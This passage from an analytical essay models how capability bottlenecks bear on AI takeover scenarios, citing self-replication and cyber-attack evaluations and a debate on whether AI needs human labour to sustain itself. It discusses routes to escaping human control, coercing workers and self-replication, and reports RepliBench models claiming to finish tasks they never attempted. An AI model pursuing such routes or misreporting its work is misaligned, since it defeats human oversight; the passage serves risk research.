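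The opposite error comes from listing many alternatives. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that small overestimates across a long list of routes add up. If ten independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65 percent. If all ten would fail for the same reason, such as AI systems being unable to hold to a plan, the right answer may be close to 10 percent. Shared components matter here for the same reason as in the last-arrival model.

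Correlation also means that a new model generation may improve all four links at once. Raising each by a tenth of its value would lift the total from 15 to 22 percent, while raising only one would lift it to less than 17 percent. If AI progress usually works this way, the weakest link is still why the total is low, but the total can grow quickly without a breakthrough on that link.

### Substitution

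The three models so far don't let one component make up for another within a route. Economists have a formula that lets the analyst choose how far it can. With two inputs of equal weight, $X_1$ and $X_2$, the combined level is:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} X_1^{\frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} X_2^{\frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma - 1}}$$

The parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. At zero the formula gives the smaller input, at one it gives the geometric mean, and as σ grows without limit it approaches the ordinary average. Suppose that AI systems score 100 on planning and 1 on physical work:

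| σ | Combined level | If planning doubles to 200 | If physical work doubles to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Unlimited | 50.5 | 100.5 | 51 |

When σ is 0.5, even infinite planning would raise the combined level only to 2. If the route required a level of 5, physical work would have to rise from 1 to about 2.6, and better planning alone would not be enough. When σ is 1, the systems already exceed 5. Two analysts who agree on every score and threshold can therefore still disagree about whether physical work limits the scenario if they use different values of σ. When substitution is very easy, improving the input that is already strong helps most.

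#### From O-rings to weak links

The economics behind low substitution goes back to *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), which models production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can spoil the product. The name refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, though its other parts were in order. The blog post *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development* (Collins, 2013) calculates that when ten tasks each go 95 percent right, output is only about 60 percent of its full value. The percentages multiply, as in a chain of probabilities.

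Kremer's model assumes that quantity can't replace quality. In the model, as the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains, several low-skill workers can't do the job of one high-skill worker. This assumption is doubtful for AI systems that can run as many copies, at least on tasks where a failed attempt has few consequences. If the systems have a 30 percent chance of successfully directing people and get three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 66 percent, which raises the chance that the whole chain succeeds from 15 to 33 percent. The assumption is much more plausible if the first failure alerts defenders.

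Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, used the same idea to explain differences in income between countries. When inputs complement one another, problems at one point in a production chain can sharply reduce output. An earlier version, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, also covers the case where inputs are easy to substitute. The best performers then matter disproportionately, much as the most likely route does among several alternatives.

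#### What the work on AI automation adds

Charles Jones has since applied weak links to AI in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti 2026), which models an economy of many tasks with σ set at 0.3, so that the scarcest task limits output. In the simulations, if AI continues historical patterns, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have automated the last weak links.

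The evidence for a low σ is indirect. Most studies find that capital and labour substitute poorly, with estimates between about 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower still. They also note that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily stand in for everything else, that share should have risen. The paper is a preliminary version, and it uses queries to ChatGPT to measure which tasks became automated, an approach Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

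Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between the two camps to this assumption. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor rejects the conclusion and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario Jones considers, because Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come sooner. Agreeing on a value of σ would not settle that part of the dispute, which is about when automation will arrive.

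*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) also warns against averaging. In its model, the qualities of different tasks multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better. An index that averages how exposed each task is to AI therefore overstates how many workers AI will displace. In a takeover scenario, progress on one component could similarly free effort for the weakest one, which an analyst who holds the other scores fixed would miss.

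*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) scores each task by its least automatable step. If AI can fully automate four steps of a task but can't do the fifth at all, the task scores zero, whereas an average would give 0.8. Across the tasks of an occupation, the paper uses a weighted average, since someone can still benefit from automating half of a job. A takeover analyst faces the same choice of rule at each level, because a route may need every component, while a component such as planning may consist of skills that partly replace one another.

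There are two reasons not to apply σ = 0.3 to a takeover scenario. The economic estimates describe whole industries, which must keep producing what customers want, while AI systems pursuing one goal could drop any task that their route doesn't need. And nobody has a common scale for scoring planning at 100 and physical work at 1. The formula is still useful for finding how easy substitution would have to be before a bottleneck disappeared, and the analyst can then ask whether that is plausible. RAND's claim that its four conditions are jointly necessary amounts to setting σ at zero.

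Weak links also help attackers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link can stop a whole chain. AI systems with large gaps in their capabilities can be able to break a financial system while being far from able to run one. The analyst has to decide whether the outcome requires AI systems to keep a chain working or only to break someone else's. In the second case, the analyst needs to find the defenders' weakest link.

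### The critical path

The models of arrival concern when a route becomes possible, not how long it would then take to carry out. Project managers work out that time with the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. GAO's guide defines total float, or slack, as the time a step can slip before it delays the end of the project.

Suppose AI systems already have lasting control but still depend on human labour, and want to build a plant that makes spare parts for power stations. The design has to come first. Work on construction, software and materials can then proceed in parallel, and start-up needs all three.

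| Step | Duration (months) | Earliest start | Latest start | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the plant | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build it | 18 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Write the control software | 6 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Obtain materials | 4 | 3 | 17 | 14 |
| Start up and test | 5 | 21 | 21 | 0 |

The critical path runs through design, construction and start-up and takes 26 months. The software takes 6 months and is not on this path, so systems that could write it in an afternoon would save no time. Cutting construction from 18 months to 5 would shorten the project by only 12 months, to 14, because the software would then be on the critical path.

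GAO warns that an important activity is not necessarily critical, and that a mundane one such as training can delay a whole programme. A long step is not necessarily critical either, because it can have plenty of slack. In a takeover scenario, the most alarming step may have months of slack while deliveries determine the finish date.

The order of steps also affects the time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of AI automation, finds that the gains depend on how AI-suitable tasks are arranged in a workflow as well as on how many there are, because each hand-off adds overhead. For example, three machine steps followed by three human steps require one hand-off, while alternating them requires five. A scenario that depends on people for small steps scattered through the work could therefore be much slower than the number of those steps suggests.

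Adding the duration to the date the last component arrives is right when the systems can do nothing useful until every component is ready. Otherwise, the schedule has to account for when each component arrives. Suppose everything needed for the plant arrives in year 2, except a skill required only for start-up, which arrives in year 4. Systems that waited for the full set would finish six years and two months from now. If they began in year 2 instead, they could begin start-up as soon as the missing skill arrived and finish five months later.

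### Match the model to the claim

| Claim | Suitable model | What the analyst has to state |
|---|---|---|
| "It can't happen until robots are good enough" | Last arrival | Every route, with the arrival date of each component |
| "It probably won't happen before a given year" | Uncertain arrival | A range for each date, and which dates move together |
| "The chance is 5 percent" | Chain of probabilities | Why each step is necessary, and its probability given the earlier ones |
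| "Better planning will make up for weak robots" | Substitution | How far one component can replace another, and over what range |
| "We would have years to respond" | Critical path | The order of the steps, their durations and which can overlap |

The claim "Robots are the bottleneck, so we have ten years" combines a forecast of when robots will arrive with a judgement that nothing can substitute for them. The analyst should test the judgement first, because the forecast is irrelevant if people or simpler machines can do the work.

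When the numbers are little better than guesses, the last-arrival model is usually the best place to start because it needs the least information. The analyst can rerun it with early and late dates for each component to see whether the answer changes. In the first example, directing people binds whenever planning arrives before year 4, so it makes no difference whether planning takes one year or three. It would be worth gathering more evidence on whether planning takes three years or five, since that could change the answer.

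## Gather evidence on each component

The dates, probabilities and levels in these calculations have to come from tests of real systems. Evaluators can test components one at a time, run a whole chain of steps to see where attempts stop, or compare what each step costs with and without AI. The best-documented tests cover self-replication and hacking, which evaluators can simulate on isolated computers.

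### Test one component at a time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a set of tests for autonomous replication, the ability that agents would most need to persist outside human control. For AISI's *RepliBench* (2025), the team adapted fault-tree analysis to split this ability into four domains, then split each domain until it had tasks that a model could attempt:

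- obtaining the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- obtaining money or computing
- installing copies on new computers
- persistence, meaning keeping access to those computers and staying outside human control

The benchmark in the *RepliBench* paper has 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 families, and on 9 when only the hardest version of each counted.

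Those scores overstate how well a model would do without retries, because they measure the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 6.7 percent of the time scores 50 percent. A model with that success rate in all four domains would get through the whole chain about once in 50,000 tries if it had one attempt at each, and about 6 percent of the time if it had ten.

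Models did well at getting computing power from commercial providers, and they could obtain weights when security was simple. They struggled to get past more realistic defences around the weights, to install copies that could make further copies, and to keep a deployment running. They also failed identity checks, which matter mainly for funding. Replication had no single limiting component in 2025, because models were weak in several domains that it requires together.

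Not every domain applies to every system. For example, nobody has to steal a model's weights if the developer has published them. *RepliBench* also warns that replication could soon emerge with human assistance. Evaluators therefore have to compare the test results with the list of routes before they can identify the limiting capability.

AISI claims only that a model unable to do all the tasks probably can't replicate itself. This depends on AISI having broken the ability down correctly, since a way to replicate that avoids one of the tasks would weaken the inference. A model that passes every task might still fail to replicate itself.

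The results also describe models from early 2025. AISI expected scores on the identity checks to rise soon, because better image generators had come out after the tests. Its later results are for hacking, where scores went out of date quickly. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Anyone using RepliBench today to identify the lagging domain would be relying on equally old evidence.

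### Run the whole chain

AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, has 32 sequential steps and starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), added results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model (CAISI, 2026).

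| Model | Average steps, all runs | Runs that finished | Average steps, unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | none | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | none | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | about 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | about 18 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps includes three runs that completed all 32, so the seven that failed stopped at about step 18 on average. An analyst who looked for an obstacle at step 22 would miss where the failed runs typically stopped. By July the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two results were six and seven completions in ten attempts.

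Where runs stop is more informative than the average. If most failed runs end at the same step, that step probably needs something the model lacks. If they end at many different steps, the model may have a small chance of failing at every step rather than a particular gap. If Mythos Preview had been equally likely to fail at any step, finishing three runs in ten would imply a success rate of 96.3 percent per step, and the failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. They actually lasted about six steps longer. The later steps may have been harder, or the runs may have used up their tokens, but seven failures are too few to be sure of either.

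Even a clear stall can have more than one explanation. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that such a trajectory can't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for one step or the ability to sustain a long plan. An evaluator could test this by starting a fresh run at the difficult step and supplying the results of the earlier steps. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the skill, but if it succeeds, it probably stalled the first time because it couldn't sustain the plan.

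A model may also fail a test because of a component other than the one the test is meant to measure. AISI built a second range, Cooling Tower, to test attacks on industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure was no evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May a newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026).

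Milestones within a test help locate the missing skill. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. It made partial progress but never reached the most severe stage, in which the attacker gains control of the target. The most capable models reached that stage on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 still finished The Last Ones once, so that chain either doesn't require the missing skill or requires it only against easier targets.

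#### When every run succeeds

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's Hindustan Times report, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, puts the number of completed runs at 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

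Once a model solves a cyber range every time, the range can't show where the model gets stuck. The next obstacle, if there is one, is something the range left out. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several omissions. The range had automated protection but no security team, either human or AI, to respond to an attack. It had no real users, and it was much smaller and simpler than most companies' networks. A configuration error also put the models further inside the network than AISI intended, so the test gave little evidence of whether they could get in from outside.

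AISI had switched off the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helped to review the range, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. For a takeover scenario, this is evidence that AI hacking is closer to the level needed on routes through weakly defended networks. Whether it reaches the level needed for well-defended networks remains untested.

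### Compare costs

Testing whether AI can do each step may miss what has changed if skilled people can already do them all. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger of AI in hacking is a large reduction in the money, time or rare skills that some stages of an attack require. These requirements have kept complex attacks mostly in the hands of well-funded groups. A model that does half the work of a demanding stage could let many more people carry out the attack, even though it would fail a pass-or-fail test, whereas passing a test on a stage that was always cheap and easy changes little.

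The Google DeepMind team compares its approach to how statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Its basket consists of seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service (flooding a service until it stops working). The team chose them by analysing more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of other incidents.

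Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck as "an attack stage presenting significant hurdles for the attacker", where defenders have a better chance of disrupting the attack. To find bottlenecks, they studied detailed timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in past cases. They then selected 50 unpublished challenges that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. They propose measuring how long AI takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much skill the user still needs, and how easily AI can repeat the step against many targets.

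Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40 percent on avoiding detection, 30 percent on developing malware, 11 percent on gathering information and 6 percent on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that AI at that time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Turning these success rates into savings for attackers requires judging how much of an attack stage each challenge represents.

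Their bottleneck also differs from a binding component. Suppose an attack has three stages that cost $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000, and a group can afford $75,000. Halving the cost of the most expensive stage makes the attack affordable, but so does eliminating the $30,000 stage, so neither is the only limit. Because the costs add up, a saving at one stage can pay for another. This easy substitution ends when a stage can't be bought at any price.

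Cost and time can also reveal progress after success rates have reached their maximum. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but Help Net Security reports that the median cost per run fell from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

Cheap attempts don't help if they all fail. AISI estimates that a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, but neither model ever finished. In a takeover scenario, the analyst has to compare a component's cost with what the AI systems could pay, which may be much less than a government's budget for a cyberattack.

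### From benchmark scores to scenarios

TakeOverBench tries to connect such measurements with its four scenarios. Its maintainers reviewed dozens of public benchmarks and matched the ones they found most rigorous to the nine capabilities. This is the state of TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page in April 2026:

| Capability | Benchmark | Best score | Months without a new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | ChemBench | 66% | 13 |
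| Biological weapons | Virology Capability Test | 48% | 4 |
| Cyber-offense | CyBench | 55% | 6 |
| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | 4 |
| Long-horizon planning | METR's time horizon | 12% | 4 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | 7 |
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | 4 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | MakeMeSay | 60% | 13 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | 13 |

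The table has two rows for weapons acquisition and none for deception, so any scenario that requires deception lacks a measurement for that component.

Several of TakeOverBench's scores are old. In the month when AISI described a much stronger model finishing a 32-step attack, the site's self-proliferation score still came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its cyber-offense score from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Old scores make a component look further behind than it is, so an analyst could mistake it for the limiting capability. The site's forecasts start from the latest record score, so they have the same problem. The maintainers show how many months old the scores are to press for more frequent tests.

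The capability with the lowest percentage in the table may not be the limiting one either. Planning scores 12 percent on the site's 40-hour scale, but it would have scored about 60 percent on the earlier eight-hour scale, higher than cyber-offense. The other percentages mean different things again, so ranking them all reveals little.

A benchmark can also be a poor measure of the capability it is meant to represent. ForecastBench tests how well models predict events, but political strategy means gaining and using influence, and a good forecaster may be bad at that. RepliBench's single figure of 68 percent hides uneven results across its four domains. An analyst looking for the limiting capability needs the result for each domain.

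### Good component scores and a failed whole

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks but finished The Last Ones, a cyber range, in only two of ten attempts. AISI later put the figure at three of ten. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, every current frontier model had fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026. Opus 4.6, one of the leading models at that time, never finished the range.

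Much of the gap comes from multiplying the success rates of successive steps. A model with a 71.4 percent chance of passing each expert-level step, and one attempt at each, would complete five in a row about 19 percent of the time. Over 32 equally difficult steps, a 90 percent success rate per step gives a 3 percent chance of finishing, 95 percent gives 19 percent and 99 percent gives 72 percent. A low completion rate therefore does not prove that a model plans badly.

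The same arithmetic means that modest gains on components can produce a sudden jump in success on the whole task. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber tests, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but someone who saw only the rise from 15 to 38 percent on FrontierCyber would hardly have predicted the jump on Zero Energy. An attack can also succeed while the model still fails many component tests, because an attacker needs only one way through.

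Separate tests can't reveal the gaps between components. A component test usually begins with a clear task and everything the model needs. In a real chain, the model has to work out the task from whatever incomplete or mistaken results the earlier steps left behind. An AI system that could earn money and maintain copies of itself in separate tests might be unable to do both at once, or one activity might attract attention that ended the other. An analyst who has only component scores should therefore treat the hand-offs as a separate component and give them an uncertain date or probability.

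### What a failure may really mean

Some failures come from the test conditions. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its narrow hacking tasks and connects them to tools with simple software, so that it can compare results over several years. It acknowledges that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Someone who saw only the restricted result would have mistaken the effect of the token limit for a lack of skill.

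The model version also affects results. Within about a month, a newer version of Mythos Preview raised the completion rate on The Last Ones from three in ten to six in ten. Gemini 2.0 Flash had only 30 turns on each of the DeepMind challenges, with one command per turn, and might have solved more with more turns.

A model that is unwilling to do a task can look unable to do it. In the RepliBench tests, some models claimed to have finished tasks they had taken no action on, some noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, and some skipped parts that seemed unethical. An analyst who assumes that a system has the propensity to take over can't count such refusals as evidence that it lacks the capability.

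When a model fails a test, the evaluator can relax one condition at a time before naming the tested component as the limit. The evaluator can give the model more tokens, better tools, different instructions, or a person's help where it got stuck. If more tokens are enough, the limit is money for computing. If a small amount of human help is enough, any system that can hire people may be able to take the same route. If nothing helps, the evaluator has much stronger evidence that the model lacks the skill.

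### The component nobody measures

Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluations of hacking concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglect evasion and persistence. Gemini's success rate was 6 percent on exploiting vulnerabilities and 40 percent on evading detection. An analyst relying on the usual tests would have missed one of its strongest skills, and could just as easily miss a model's weakest skill.

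Leaving an unmeasured component out of the calculation amounts to assuming that it is already good enough, while scoring it at zero makes it the bottleneck by default. Suppose a route needs planning, which arrives in year 2, funding, which arrives in year 3, and deception, for which there is no reliable test. If AI systems can already deceive people well enough, funding is the bottleneck and the route opens in year 3. If they can't until year 8, deception is the bottleneck and the route opens then. The entry for deception should therefore be a range from now to year 8, with a note that which component is the bottleneck depends on where in that range deception arrives.

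A rough test of deception would then be worth more than a better test of planning, even though planning is easier to measure. New tests take time to build, and capabilities can overtake them before they are ready. AISI took five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy test, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that "it was solved the first time we used it".

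## Test the claim that physical action is the limit

A common objection to takeover scenarios is that AI systems depend on people for physical work. Their chips fail, the buildings that house them need cooling, and their electricity comes from power stations that people fuel and repair. Without those people, the computers would eventually stop, so a takeover would have to wait for robots that can do the work.

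Few people dispute that AI systems depend on physical work. But the claim that physical action is the limit also rests on the assumption that only robots could do this work for systems outside human control. If hired people, simpler machines or some new technology could replace robots, physical action would limit only the outcomes those substitutes couldn't help bring about.

### What self-sufficiency would take

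In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI in Planned Obsolescence as a clearer forecasting target than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in many ways. Self-sufficient AI means an AI population that could keep copying itself after every human had died. At first, it could add copies just by making its software more efficient. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

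The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. AI systems might be able to maintain a power grid with robots while companies still employed people to do it. If everyone then died, the systems would have to build and deploy the robots before the grid failed. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own production, and doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

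Machines can be highly productive without being self-sufficient. Another Planned Obsolescence post defines "adequacy" as the point at which machines can first produce anything in a sector without people. Tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but output would still fall to zero if every human stopped farming. An AI industry that needed people for only 1 percent of its work could also stop completely without them.

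In the same post, Cotra expects AI systems to overtake people at AI research first, within roughly five years. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need, and automating the remaining work would then mainly require manufacturing enough machines for them to operate. If she is right, faster AI research would also bring robots sooner, so robots are not an independent component.

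### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years below 10 percent. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee explain why their forecasts differ so much.

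#### Hands or brains

Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because the AI that controls them is not good enough. If so, better AI would make the existing robots useful, and the question would become how many there are. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and moves precisely, and picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated, raised the possibility that robots lack even the sensors needed to collect training data for such skills. She added that other sensors might make up for this, as lidar makes up for the limits of cameras in self-driving cars.

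Having a skilled person operate a robot remotely could help show whether the robot's hardware or its AI is the limit. If the person can repair a pump with the robot, the hardware is good enough for that task and the AI is the limit. If the person fails, better AI probably won't help much until the hardware improves.

#### Repair

Lee considers durability as important as dexterity. A prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Lee also gives the example of Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that seemed ready when he watched it at a university six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think it needed any major breakthrough. He suspects the reason is the cost of engineering and maintenance,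 but he isn't sure.

#### Scaling

Cotra asks whether, once everyone agrees that a robot body is good enough and production doubles every year, forecasters should simply extend the trend, as they do for solar panels. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once production takes off, but he doesn't think reliability improves as predictably. Waymo's cars could handle 99 percent of situations about ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when they would handle 99.99 percent.

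He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. That is much less than his median of fifty years, so most of his disagreement with Cotra must be about when a robot with human abilities will exist, which evidence on factory output will not settle.

#### Unwritten skill

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of what workers know about the settings a particular machine needs isn't in any book.

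Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems will be able to work things out from textbooks and by trial and error. Lee doubts the first point, since replacing the staff might not make a chip factory run much faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, which AI companies badly want. Collier points out that the incentive is weaker in the many small industries that supply the chip makers. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover those industries.

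Unwritten skill is an obstacle only if the skilled workers are gone or refuse to work. If AI systems gained lasting control while chip engineers kept their jobs, the engineers' knowledge would still be available. Lee's thought experiment is therefore only weak evidence about control, though it is strong evidence about extinction.

### People in place of robots

In his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky makes the best-known argument that AI systems could defeat civilisation without bodies. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to do so using only the internet. They could earn money, recruit human allies by persuasion, payment or threats, and operate machines remotely. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

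Replying in the comments on an Understanding AI article, Lee grants the AI systems a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asks how they would turn these into an army. Large factories need permits, and local authorities would want to meet whoever runs the company. Recruits would wonder what they were building, and some would report it. He thinks a top-tier military also takes natural resources, infrastructure and time, so governments would notice the attempt and stop it.

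This is a good reply to the idea of a secret military build-up. It is weaker against Karnofsky's default scenario, in which people do most of the work of spreading AI through the economy because it is profitable. Factories that their owners, workers and government all want would not need to be hidden. The human workforce would already be doing its job when the AI systems took control, and the systems would only have to keep it working.

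Keeping it there might be very hard. Lee agrees that an AI model could in theory run a whole society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively. But he doesn't think people would put up with it, and says he hopes they wouldn't.

An AI that sought lasting control and kept humans working could therefore use people it paid, persuaded or coerced instead of robots. If it instead caused human extinction, people could help only beforehand, by building the machines that would replace them.

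### Can AI turn unskilled people into skilled ones?

AI systems would need less cooperation from experts if they could direct unskilled workers instead. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, treats this as the first stage of industrial growth. AI systems would watch workers through phones and sensors, advise them in real time and coordinate whole factories. Forethought expects this stage to come before fully autonomous factories because it requires only cognitive advances.

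The research note estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold, with a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run organisations and two from people moving from office work into manual jobs. The first two factors are based on the gaps between average and top performers, which AI advice might not close, partly because top firms also have better equipment and customers. Forethought says it is less confident than usual in the note's methods.

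Hands-on laboratory work can be difficult for beginners, even with AI advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 beginners had eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory biology tasks without human guidance. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

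With so few successes, one more success in either group would have changed the comparison. The data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps, so the models probably helped modestly.

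Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without, but the work was harder than they expected for both groups. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The trial is only indirect evidence about AI-directed labour. Participants had to decide what to ask, and 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded an image. The AI in Cotra's scenario would see what each worker sees and speak up when something went wrong. On the other hand, the tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so real work would be harder. A repeat with 2026 models, live video and a larger group would be far more informative.

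If AI systems controlled a society that still had its technicians, they would not need to train beginners. Their ability to direct unskilled people would matter more if most experts refused to cooperate, or if the AI systems controlled only a few people.

### How many people would AI systems still need?

In the Asterisk debate, Cotra asks for a map of how many people it takes to sustain today's AI systems. She guesses tens of millions. She thinks the number matters a great deal, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain them.

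Take ten million, the low end of her guess, as the starting point and one thousand as the target. The number of halvings between them is:

$$\log_2\left(\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000}\right) \approx 13.3$$

To get there in ten years, the headcount would have to halve about every nine months, or fall tenfold about every two and a half years.

| People still needed | Reduction from ten million | Halvings | Years at one halving every nine months |
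|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 6.6 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 13.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 99.99999% | 23.3 | 17.5 |

The result depends little on the first guess of today's headcount and much more on the target. If the true number today is fifty million, the headcount would have to halve about every eight months. Cotra's own forecast is that AI systems will more likely than not need nobody within ten years, and even getting down to one person in that time would take a halving every five months.

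Steady halving is also an assumption, and an optimistic one if Lee is right about reliability. Going from 99 to 99.99 percent accounts for half of the 13.3 halvings, and the same improvement proved hard to predict for self-driving cars. Forethought's first stage would provide only about the first 2.6 halvings. Its estimate implies about six times as much output per person, leaving out the people who switch to manual jobs, since they add to the headcount.

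The AI industry is also growing. If the physical industry behind AI doubled in size every year, halving its headcount every nine months would require halving the work per unit of output about every five months. AI systems that wanted only to survive could settle for a much smaller population, but they would still need a chip industry, which may not be able to shrink very far.

Nobody has counted the people involved, so the calculation only shows what a forecast implies. Lee rejects a figure in the thousands because telephone poles, crawl spaces and mines are spread over the whole world. If a machine in a Chilean mine can do 99 percent of a job, somebody still has to be there to do the rest. Lee isn't sure whether the total would be in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

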